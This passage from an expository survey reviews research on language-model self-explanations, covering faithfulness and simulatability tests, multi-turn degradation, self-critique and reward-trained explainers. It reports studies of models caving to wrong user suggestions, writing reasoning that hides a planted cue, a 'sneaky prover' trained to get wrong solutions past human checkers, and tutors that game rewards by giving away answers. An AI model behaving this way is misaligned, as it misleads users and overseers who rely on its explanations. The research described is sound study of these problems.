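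Tran's results seem to conflict with Lee's, but the tasks were different. Lee's models could work through four options at length, whereas Tran asked for short factual answers without options. A model can find a slip in its reasoning by going over it again, but further thought is unlikely to supply a fact it never learned. When Tran gave models a retrieved sentence that contained the answer, however, they corrected 67% to 76% of these persistent errors. When the sentence didn't contain the answer, models corrected few errors, and in the worst case a model abandoned 70% of its correct answers.

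Wrong suggestions can do more damage when they come with a bad reason. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability exercises while giving them wrong suggestions in three forms. The most harmful form included a justification taken from another model's genuine mistake, and it reduced performance by 34% on average, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at the exercises but were highly vulnerable to these justifications, while Gemini 3 Flash was least affected. A system that passes the test must therefore judge whether a user's reason is sound, rather than change its answer whenever the user offers one.

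### Losing the thread over many turns

A model may also have to revise an answer when the user adds information, even if the user doesn't object to the answer. Suppose a user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and says that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. The model answers three hours. If the user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, the model has to change its answer to five hours.

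Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used this problem, which comes from a standard test, and hundreds of others in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They gave 15 models the same tasks either all at once or one detail at a time, with another language model playing the user. Performance was 39% lower on average when the details arrived over several turns. Models that received all the fragments in a single message kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting up the wording did not cause the drop.

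The models kept most of their ability, with their best results on each task falling by 16%, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled. They tended to give a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then keep relying on that answer after new details had undermined it. Reasoning models such as o3 did no better. Laban and colleagues think this may be because these models' longer replies contained more assumptions, which the models could then confuse with what the user had said.

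Repeating the user's earlier messages recovers only part of the performance lost when a request is spread over several messages. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full request and 59.1 when the details arrived one by one. It scored 65.3 when each message repeated all the earlier details, and 76.6 when a final message restated everything. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), letting models look up documents improved their answers but did not eliminate the loss.

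A model's own earlier replies can make its later answers worse. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues replaced those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, produce their final answers again. The average gain was small, 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then took 237 conversations that had gone clearly worse than the single-message version and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Each conversation had about six replies to try, so some of these improvements may be due to chance.

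Deleting a model's earlier replies stops them from misleading it, but this suits explanations poorly because the model can no longer keep to what it said or retract it, while the user still remembers it. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) left the replies in place and trained models to handle them better. The models first learned to ask for missing details before committing to an answer. They then learned to answer at the end of a conversation as their original versions would have answered the same request in one message. On school mathematics problems, this recovered 75% to 100% of the performance lost in conversation for models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

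These experiments used tasks such as writing code and solving sums. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) comes closer to explanation because it uses real patients' medical questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 for the initial question to 59.0 for the first follow-up, and Claude Haiku's fell from 72.3 to 51.9. The follow-up questions may have been harder, so the drop cannot be attributed to the conversation alone. Still, a good first answer was weak evidence that the next one would be as good.

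## When a language model explains its own answers

Users who get a strange answer from a language model often ask the model why it gave that answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a mistake that could prompt this question in *Would this change your answer?*. When asked to explain some code, Google's Gemma-3-27B claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. It returns values from 2 to 11, because the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2. A programmer who noticed the mistake might ask the model, "Why did you say that?"

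Gemma answers this question the way it answers any other, by generating text that fits the conversation so far, which now includes its own mistake. Its internal activity may carry some information about how the mistake arose, so a true answer is possible, but nothing in ordinary generation ensures that the new text describes the earlier computation. MYCIN could look up its history tree, and Glass-Box took its explanations from the decision tree that made the decision, but a language model has no such step. It has learned from many examples of people explaining their own decisions and mistakes, so it can produce a convincing explanation whether or not that explanation is true.

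Gemma might reply that it took 10 to be the upper limit. That sounds right, but it doesn't explain why Gemma did so. Karvonen and colleagues found the cause by editing the prompt. In the original code, the function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", brought the mistake back. These edits showed, without relying on Gemma's own account, that the names caused the mistake. They did not show how the model computed its answer, which would take other methods.

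### Reasons given before the answer and after it

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate the answer from both the question and this reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the answer, whereas a justification written afterwards cannot. A user who asks "Why did you say that?" is always asking for such a justification, although the model can draw on its earlier reasoning if that is still in the context window.

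Reasoning written before the answer can still omit what influenced it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues popularised a test in which researchers plant a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. If removing the cue changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should have mentioned the cue. Models at the time often followed such cues while giving other reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that this test is becoming less useful because newer models seldom follow the cues, which leaves little unfaithful reasoning for it to detect. But when Karvonen and colleagues applied their prompt-editing method to reasoning models, they still found cases in ordinary prompts where the visible reasoning did not reveal the cause of the answer.

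### Predicting the model from its explanation

Researchers often test a language model's explanation by checking whether the model's other answers match what the explanation implies. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that most people in Morocco are Muslim and do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but when asked, it said it was not. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave a false picture of how GPT-4 answers questions about pork in Casablanca.

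Chen and colleagues call the property they were testing counterfactual simulatability. It is the degree to which a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to altered questions. They measured it in four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers produce altered questions, ten per explanation in this task, with the help of language models.
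3. A reader decides what answer the explanation implies for each altered question, and sets aside any question for which it implies nothing.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the reader's predictions.

The result is the explanation's precision:

precision = correct predictions / questions on which the explanation allows a prediction

Suppose there are ten altered questions about food in Casablanca. The explanation about pork implies nothing about two of them, which concern the price of coffee and bakery opening hours. The reader predicts the model's answers to the other eight and gets six right, so the precision is 6/8, or 0.75.

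That figure alone doesn't show that the explanation helped. Someone who had seen only GPT-4's original answer might have predicted five of the eight correctly from common sense, or even all six. Later studies therefore include a baseline, in which the reader makes predictions without the explanation. If the baseline is five out of eight, the explanation has raised accuracy from 0.625 to 0.75, a gain of 0.125. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides this gain by the largest gain that was possible:

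normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Here that is 0.125/0.375, or one third, because the reader made three mistakes without the explanation and two with it. A negative value would mean that the explanation made the reader's predictions worse.

Precision also doesn't measure how much an explanation covers. "Muslims do not eat pork" allows predictions about fewer questions than "humans do not eat meat", and an explanation could have perfect precision even if it implied answers only to near-copies of the original question. Chen and colleagues separately measured the variety of questions an explanation implies answers to, which they called generality. The two scores were unrelated, so broad explanations were no more reliable than narrow ones.

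On yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81.1% when it reasoned first and 83.9% when it justified its answer afterwards. GPT-3.5 scored about 77% either way. These figures are less impressive than they look, because guessing at random would get about half of such questions right and the study had no baseline without explanations. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012, where 1 is a perfect correlation), although the raters agreed with one another moderately well. Readers therefore can't identify the explanations that predict the model's behaviour by choosing the ones that sound best.

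*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the idea to tasks such as summarising news, where a reader cannot predict the model's exact words. If the model explains that a summary should include the key event, the reader can predict only that its summary of another article will mention that article's key event.

### What 28 people could predict

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) reported a test with human readers and a baseline. It used the same kind of yes-or-no question as Chen and colleagues, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 each explained their answer to a question in two ways, by reasoning before answering and by justifying the answer afterwards. Hong and Roth then created seven sets of altered questions. Language models wrote three of the sets freely,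 and the other four followed fixed patterns, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

The 28 participants were students, most of whom used language models often. They tried to predict GPT-4's answers to the altered versions of 50 questions, first without its explanation of the original question and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

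A gain of two percentage points in a study this small may be due to chance, and practice may also have helped, since participants saw the explanations only in the second phase. Their confidence rose much more than the gain in accuracy justified. One participant correctly predicted how GPT-4 would answer a question about whether police work is dangerous, then switched to the wrong answer after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. Explanations helped more when they stated a rule that applied directly to the altered question, and helped little when the alteration changed a condition they had not mentioned. Participants did worst on questions that reversed an assumption in the original, getting only 36% right without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than guessing.

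Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions, and these "judges" appeared to gain far more from the explanations than people did. The weaker judge's score rose by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. But the judges could decline to make a prediction, which counted as a mistake, whereas people always had to choose. In one test of GPT-4's reasoning, the weaker judge attempted 57% of the questions without the explanation and 91% with it, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. Most of its gain came from attempting more questions. The judges also agreed with the human participants on only about 60% of predictions, so their scores are a poor substitute for a test with people.

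### When reasoning first seems to help

The January study found almost no difference between reasoning written before the answer and justification written after it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, published in June, found a very large one. This time three smaller models answered questions about a passage of text, and another language model, GPT-5 mini, predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage. The table gives the gain in accuracy over the baseline, in percentage points:

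| Test | Reasoning before | Justification after |
|---|---|---|
| January: yes-or-no questions, weaker judge | 30.2 | 31.5 |
| January: yes-or-no questions, stronger judge | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| June: passages, Llama-3-8B | 24.0 | 3.2 |
| June: passages, Mistral-7B | 18.4 | 2.8 |
| June: passages, Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 4.5 |

The June result supports reasoning that comes first less strongly than it appears to, because much of the gain comes from information about the passage rather than about the model. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the answers of the other two models, accuracy still rose by 18.2 points on average, about three quarters of the gain for Llama itself. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. This helped the judge predict that the model would decline to say when the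 Eastern office was founded, as any careful model would. The justifications also had to be concise, so they had less room for such facts. The remaining quarter of the gain may reflect something particular to Llama.

### The favourable case

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides the broadest evidence that models' explanations of their own answers are informative. In it, 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered questions based on seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to resign. They also answered altered questions, based on other real records that differed from the original in at most two respects, such as age and chest pain. Five language models then predicted the answers to the altered questions, with and without seeing the explanations of the original answers.

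On average, every model's explanations raised accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the mistakes. The gain varied widely by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

In one such dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers on each side it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve into the men. Any reader who relied on its stated principle would have predicted the opposite. Explanations misled all five predictors in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models in the sample, and in up to 15% for the smallest.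 So even though explanations help on average, a user can't count on any particular one.

An explanation can fail a test of faithfulness without being misleading, because no explanation can perfectly predict an answer that partly depends on chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* objects that existing tests overlook how a language model's answers and explanations can vary each time it is asked the same question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated how much this mattered for two models by asking them the same questions repeatedly. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 78%, compared with 36% from the model's explanations. For Gemma-3-27B the figures were 91% and 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for some, but less than half, of the shortfall in both models.

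Another concern is that any sensible explanation might help the predictor, even one from a different model. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped the predictor more in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families.

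The paper attributes this advantage to "privileged self-knowledge", information that a model has about itself and an observer lacks. A simpler possibility is that a model that tends to give age a lot of weight in diagnoses also tends to mention age when explaining them. Its explanations would then fit its own answers slightly better than an observer's would, even if they weren't based on the computation behind a particular answer. In either case, an explanation by a model that had no part in the decision provided most of the benefit.

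### "What would have changed your answer?"

Two of the same researchers had earlier tested a more demanding kind of self-knowledge. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for counterfactual explanations of their own predictions. For example, if a model rates a patient as being at high risk of heart disease, a clinician might ask what would have to be different for it to predict low risk. A tool like Glass-Box searches for the answer, but the models in this study had to state it directly.

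The researchers kept the tasks small enough to know every correct answer. In one, the model used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers obtained a prediction for each of the 1,920 possible combinations, so they knew exactly where the model's answer changed. They then asked the model to alter a case so that the prediction would be reversed, and checked the altered case in a new chat.

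When the models could change as much as they liked, 97% of their counterfactuals on the income task reversed the prediction, but most changed far more than necessary. Asked what would make it value a house at over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 often chose the largest house the task allowed, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That answer is correct, but the user learns almost nothing from it about the point at which the prediction changes. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models changed too little, and only 36% of their counterfactuals on the income task reversed the prediction. Across all three tasks, they found the exact smallest change about 15% of the time. A patient given a counterfactual that changed too little could reach the stated blood pressure and still be rated high-risk by the model.

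These results are compatible with the favourable ones, because an explanation such as "age counted heavily" can help a reader predict other answers without showing the age at which the model's answer would change.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out two possible explanations for the models' failures. One model's predictions were stable enough that 91% of its failed counterfactuals still failed under 50 rewordings of the task, and the reasoning models could compare the sizes of different changes almost perfectly. But in the 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning that the researchers read, the model never tried to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if some other system had made the prediction. Instructing it to predict itself raised its success rate on the house-price task only from 21% to 23%. The researchers attribute the failures to standard training, which never rewards a model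 for correctly predicting what it would do in another conversation. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a more capable model would not necessarily have had more practice at predicting itself.

### Training models to describe themselves

Karvonen and colleagues provided this missing training. They used a strong model to find unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, propose causes and test each one by editing the prompt, as with the renamed inputs. These tests produced yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether renaming the two inputs would have changed what Gemma said about randomNum. They then trained a model to answer these questions correctly as follow-ups to its own transcript.

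Both trained models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 397 billion, became much better at this. The improvement carried over to a new source of prompts, and to the older tests with planted cues, which neither model had trained on. The trained models predicted their own behavior about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did, which had not had this training and saw only the same transcript and question.

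The researchers then tested for privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves, and also trained each on data about the other. A model that could consult its own workings should have learned to predict itself better than the other model could, but neither did. This conflicts with the small advantage that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reported, but that study used mostly larger models, without special training, and examined free-form explanations. Karvonen and colleagues also note that their result conflicts with earlier research, in which Belinda Li and colleagues found privileged access in tests with planted cues. Any advantage that models have in explaining themselves seems to be small and to depend on the test.

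A yes-or-no prediction is less useful than an explanation because it leaves the user to think of the possible cause herself. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give full explanations, the larger model got better at recognising when a planted cue had caused its answer, from 59% to 68%, but the smaller one did not improve. On ordinary prompts, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and these claims were often wrong. Explanations from separate tools that read a model's internal activity did not help predictors.

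Reports of internal states are even harder to check. If a model claims that it gave a cautious answer because it suspected a test, no simple edit to the prompt can remove only that suspicion. Developers have looked for such unspoken suspicions with tools that read a model's internal activity, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that nobody knows the right answer in these cases. Their own tests cover only causes that a change to the prompt can reveal, so success on them would be at best indirect evidence that a model's reports of its internal states are true.

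### What asking again can add

Follow-up questions are useful when they produce claims that the user can test. The programmer could ask Gemma whether it would have made the same mistake if the inputs had been named "a" and "b". She can then rename them, submit the code again and compare the result with Gemma's answer. Asking what a vague explanation implies makes it more specific and can produce more predictions to test. Chen and colleagues suggested studying explanations in dialogue because follow-up questions could also reveal what the model knows or assumes.

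She should run the test in a new chat, because the original answer could otherwise influence the model. She should also run it more than once. Gemma gave a correct description in 4 of its 30 responses to the original code, so a single correct response after the change could easily be luck.

She can't confirm an explanation by asking for it again. Gemma may repeat that it mistook 10 for the upper limit simply because its first explanation is already in the conversation. A new chat removes that influence, but the same model may produce the same plausible explanation for the same reasons as before, so a matching answer isn't independent evidence. If she presses the model until it changes its account, the change may only reflect the tendency of many models to agree with a user who objects. Another model's opinion is somewhat more independent, but it is also a guess until someone tests it.

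Many people who need an explanation cannot test it. A loan applicant can question a bank's chatbot at length, but she cannot check its claims about how changes to her application would have affected the decision unless the bank lets her submit altered versions.

Some assistants are designed to show users only a summary of the reasoning that preceded an answer. A user can't ask about a step that the summary leaves out, and she can't tell whether an oddity in the summary was in the original reasoning or arose when a model condensed it.

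## How explanations are improved automatically

Most people can't test an AI system's explanations, but its developers can, and some systems can test their own before replying. Researchers use these tests to improve explanations without waiting for a listener to object. A self-optimising system does this in a loop with four parts: an explanation, a score, a change meant to raise the score, and a place to store the change.

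| Version | Source of the score | What changes | Where the change stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision before the reply | Self-criticism or an outside checker | The explanation | This answer |
| Learning during use | Listeners' results | The choice of strategy | A record of one user or of many |
| Training | A student, a person or a checking program | The model's behaviour | The model's weights |

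A bad score does much more damage when it is used to change the model's weights (its parameters) than to revise an answer for one listener, because a change to the weights affects every later conversation.

### Drafting, criticising and rewriting

The simplest loop needs only one model. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, had four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters revise explanations of their own answers:

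1. The model answers a question.
2. It explains the answer.
3. It receives feedback, which is either its own written criticism of the explanation or a list of the five words in the question that mattered most to the answer.
4. It rewrites the explanation in the light of the feedback and leaves the answer alone.
5. It goes through steps 3 and 4 up to three times in all.

The list of words came either from asking the model or from a feature attribution calculated from its internal activity. To score the explanations, the researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into each question. If "A man eats soup" becomes "A man noisily eats soup" and the model's answer changes, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention "noisily". The researchers counted an explanation as unfaithful if it left the word out.

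| Method | Unfaithful explanations |
|---|---|
| First draft | 54.8% |
| Most typical of 20 drafts | 49.7% |
| Written self-criticism | 47.6% |
| Five words that the model named | 37.2% |
| Five words picked out by the model's attention weights | 36.0% |

Wang and Atanasova expected self-criticism to work because only the model has access to its own reasoning. The tests of privileged access in the previous section give that premise little support. In their experiments, the model's free-form criticism helped less than any other kind of feedback and produced the longest explanations.

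The better results for word lists are partly due to how the test works. The feedback lists words from the question for the model to include in its explanation, and the test then checks whether the explanation contains a word from the question. An explanation that mentions "noisily" without saying that it changed the answer would pass. Explanations also grew longer with each round, which gave the inserted word more chances to appear.

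Research on mathematics and other reasoning problems, which scores whether the final answer is right, shows more clearly when self-criticism fails. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time did not improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that models can correct errors when told where they are. In *RealCritic* (2025), a benchmark that judges a criticism by the correction it leads to, the reasoning model o1-mini was the only one tested that improved by criticising its own work.

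Later work has produced gains, but they can be small. According to *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding a criticism stage before each revision raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 65.0% to 67.5% on one set of competition problems and from 44.9% to 47.2% on another. Criticism also takes extra computation, which a developer could instead use to generate several answers and choose the most common one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* recommends using that method as a baseline.

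Self-criticism often fails because the model checks its answer with the same knowledge that produced the mistake. Gemma misread randomNum(10, 2) because the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and it might well misread them again on review. Running the function a hundred times would produce a 10 or an 11 and expose the mistake. Another option is to train the critic. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a criticism according to how much the revised response improves on the first one, so a criticism that sounds perceptive but doesn't lead to a better response gets no reward.

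### Finding the faulty step with a theorem prover

A theorem prover is a program that checks whether a conclusion follows logically from stated facts. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) combines a theorem prover with language models to check explanations of why one statement follows from another. For example, the fact that a violin is an instrument explains why a woman playing the violin is playing an instrument. Because these explanations are about a subject, the prover tests their logic, not whether they faithfully describe a model's workings.

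With GPT-4, the share of logically valid explanations rose from 36% to 84% on the easiest of three problem sets and from 2% to 37% on the hardest. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, then improved the method, which now works as follows:

1. A language model translates the premise, the explanation and the conclusion into formal logic.
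2. The prover reports errors of syntax, and the model fixes them. The system also checks whether the facts in the explanation contradict one another, because anything at all follows from a contradiction.
3. The prover tries to derive the conclusion. If it succeeds, the explanation is valid.
4. If it fails, the model sketches a proof in small steps, and the prover tries each step.
5. The model receives the step that failed and rewrites the explanation to repair it.
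6. The system drops any facts that the proof did not use and starts again, up to ten times.

In one example, the premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, the conclusion is that there are people outside, and the only explanation given is that the man and woman are at the park. The prover accepts the early steps but stops at the last one because the explanation leaves out that men and women are people and that anyone at a park is outside. A human reader would supply both facts without noticing they were missing.

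The table gives the share of valid explanations with the model DeepSeek-V3, on 100 problems from each set:

| Problem set | Sentences per explanation | At first | After revision | After revision, 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 1 | 41% | 95% | 69% |
| QASC | Usually 2 | 17% | 90% | 38% |
| WorldTree | 1 to 16 | 7% | 73% | 31% |

Feedback helps much more when it identifies the faulty step. On WorldTree, GPT-4o reached 56% when it was given the failed step, but 17% when it was told only whether the proof had succeeded. This fits the 2023 finding that models can correct errors when given their location.

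A valid explanation can still be false. If the language model writes that all animals are mammals, the prover will derive that a lizard is a mammal. The 2025 system therefore has the language model check words such as "all" and "some" against its world knowledge. When the researchers removed this check, DeepSeek's share of valid explanations rose slightly on two of the three sets, but people who inspected the translations found more errors of this kind, which the prover's score does not measure.

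### Learning from listeners which explanation works

When a system revises an explanation before replying, it relies on a model or a program to judge the explanation. A system could also learn from how its explanations affect listeners. Around 1990, Paris and Moore wanted explanation systems to improve their strategies through experience with users, although their own system could not do this.

Suppose a clinic's chatbot explains what a positive result on a screening test means. One person in 100 has the disease. The test detects 90% of the people who have it, but also comes back positive for 10% of those who don't. The chatbot can choose between two explanations:

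- The short one says that the test is 90% accurate, that false alarms happen, and that the doctor will arrange a second test.
- The counting one asks the patient to imagine 1,000 people. Ten have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. Of the other 990, 99 test positive as well. Only 9 of the 108 people with a positive result, or 1 in 12, have the disease.

This is a simple decision problem. The state is what the chatbot knows about the listener, such as whether she is new to statistics. The action is the explanation it chooses. The reward is 1 if she can then answer a question about a different test with different figures, and 0 if she can't. For each combination of state and action, the chatbot stores an estimate *V* of the average reward and updates it after the *n*th trial with reward *r*:

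new *V* = old *V* + (*r* − old *V*)/*n*

Suppose 7 of 20 newcomers to statistics answered correctly after the short explanation and 14 of 20 after the counting one. The estimates are 0.35 and 0.70. If the next newcomer gets the counting explanation and answers correctly, that explanation's estimate rises to 0.70 + 0.30/21, or about 0.71.

The chatbot shouldn't always choose the explanation with the higher estimate, because a few unlucky early results could permanently rule out a good strategy. It might give one newcomer in ten the short explanation to keep testing it. If the estimates are accurate, this lowers the overall success rate from 70% to 66.5%, and the loss falls on the patients who get the worse explanation.

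One user's record contains too little evidence for this method. A patient who reads three explanations cannot provide 20 trials of each strategy, so the chatbot has to pool results from many people and learn what suits people of her type. Even with pooling, 20 trials of every combination of five strategies and ten types of listener would require 1,000 conversations, each ending in a test question.

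SNAPE, the program that explains a board game, also treats explaining as a decision problem, but it learns only about the listener. Its designers wrote the formulas for how well repetitions and examples work. A version that learned its strategies would replace those formulas with results from earlier listeners.

When an explanation takes several turns, the result at the end doesn't show which turn was responsible. Learning that from people would take far more conversations than in the clinic's example, so researchers have used simulated students, which can be given thousands of lessons and aren't harmed by bad ones.

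### Training an explainer on what a student can do

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a language model to explain solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Their "teacher" sees both the problem and the solution and writes the explanation that connects them. A second language model, the student, reads the explanation, and the teacher receives the reward

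reward = understanding − *λ* × leaps

The first term is higher when the explanation makes the student more likely to produce the correct solution. On its own, it would reward a teacher that just repeated the solution. The second term prevents this by comparing how likely the teacher and the student are to write each successive word of the explanation. Only the teacher has seen the solution, so this comparison lowers the reward for leaps, which are steps that seem natural only to someone who knows the answer. The constant *λ* sets how much leaps lower the reward.

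The researchers then used the explanations to train new student models. This training raised the average score of a student with 7 billion parameters from 39.2% to 49.5% on three sets of hard problems. Training it instead on much larger models' reasoning, which earlier researchers had cleaned up for this use, raised the average to only 46.6%. The advantage over that training was 4.6 percentage points on graduate-level science questions but only 0.8 on one set of mathematics problems. The method finds explanations that suit a language model, and a person may find different steps difficult.

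Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained a tutor to hold a conversation. The state includes the problem, the dialogue so far and what the student knows, which the tutor has to infer from what the student writes. An action is the tutor's next message, and the reward comes only at the end. The student is an unmodified language model with 8 billion parameters that makes real mistakes instead of being told to act confused.

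An earlier tutor, TutorRL, was rewarded when the student solved the problem they had just discussed, with the tutor's messages still in view. The easiest way to earn that reward is to state the answer. Macina and colleagues instead test the student on a new problem with the same structure and hide the tutor's messages, so only what the student wrote in its own turns can help. The tutor's reward is the student's normalised gain, calculated as in the previous section but from the student's results before and after the lesson. A student that solves the problem in 40% of attempts before the lesson and 55% after it has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. If another model judges that the tutor said something false or gave the solution away, the tutor receives a penalty instead.

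The researchers removed these features one at a time from a tutor with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Student's gain | Dialogues in which the tutor gave the solution | Replies preferred to a human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the penalty | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without the new problem in the test | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

An automatic scoring model made the comparisons with human teachers. Students gained almost the same amount from the tutors with and without the penalty, even though the tutor without it gave away the solution about twice as often. A simulated student gained as much from copying an answer as from working it out, so the reward did not discourage giving away solutions, and a better test alone was not enough to prevent it. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

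The training also changed the tutor's behavior in ways nobody had specified. In the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves. But the tutor stopped setting independent work altogether. Working alone helps a student over several problems, but each training dialogue covered only one, so the score could not reflect that never setting independent work is poor tutoring.

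### Training explanations that someone can check

A reader may need to know whether a solution is right more than how to solve the next problem. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to write solutions that are easy to check, a property they call legibility. They used three kinds of model:

- A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
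- A helpful prover earns its reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A sneaky prover earns its reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The provers and the verifier train in alternating rounds. Each new verifier trains on the sneaky prover's misleading solutions, which makes it harder to fool, and the helpful prover then has to convince this stricter verifier. The researchers also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The drop in accuracy is concerning because it means the same procedure also produced a model that was better at getting wrong solutions past human readers.

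Requiring one model's solutions to be both correct and easy to check can make them less accurate, an effect called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between two models. The first solves the problem and stays fixed, while the second learns to translate the solution into a form that a verifier can check. The system keeps its accuracy because the translator has no influence on the answer. The evidence for better legibility is so far only qualitative and doesn't include a study of human readers. A translated solution also explains only why the answer is right, not how the first model found it.

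When a model explains its own output, the score has to measure faithfulness. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models when a second model, the simulator, could use their reasoning to predict their answers to altered questions. In one version, the original question contains a planted cue, such as the user's opinion, and the altered question omits it. If the simulator wrongly predicts the answer to the altered question, the model being trained gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that the simulator predicts correctly. Training then uses the successful rewrites as examples to follow and the misleading originals as examples to avoid.

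One question came from a woman who had eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving. She asked whether this was morally unacceptable and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her, saying that eating a doughnut is a minor matter. After training, it called the act inconsiderate, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer as before. Training rewarded only faithfulness, so it made the explanation more faithful without making the model less willing to defer to her.

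On a set of logic questions, the share of cue-swayed answers whose reasoning revealed the cue's influence rose from 12% to 87%, while false claims of influence stayed below 3%. The benefits were much smaller when the altered questions were ordinary variations without planted cues, where the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points. On two of the four sets of such questions, the gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, since a simulator that never saw the reasoning also improved. The method also did little for cues that argued against an answer rather than for one. Training on one type of altered question did not improve results on the other, so a developer would need examples of many kinds of influence.

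### Which explanation the score selects

Every version of the loop improves whatever its score measures, and the most readily available score is whether people like the explanation. Return to the clinic's chatbot, and suppose that it also asks newcomers to statistics to rate each explanation. These invented figures continue the earlier example:

| Explanation | Average rating | Correct on a question about a different test |
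|---|---|---|
| Short | 4.6 out of 5 | 35% |
| Counting | 3.8 out of 5 | 70% |

A chatbot that learns from ratings will choose the short explanation, which is friendly and quick to read. One that learns from test results will choose the counting explanation. A developer might try to combine the two scores, with a weight *w* for satisfaction:

reward = *w* × satisfaction + (1 − *w*) × test result

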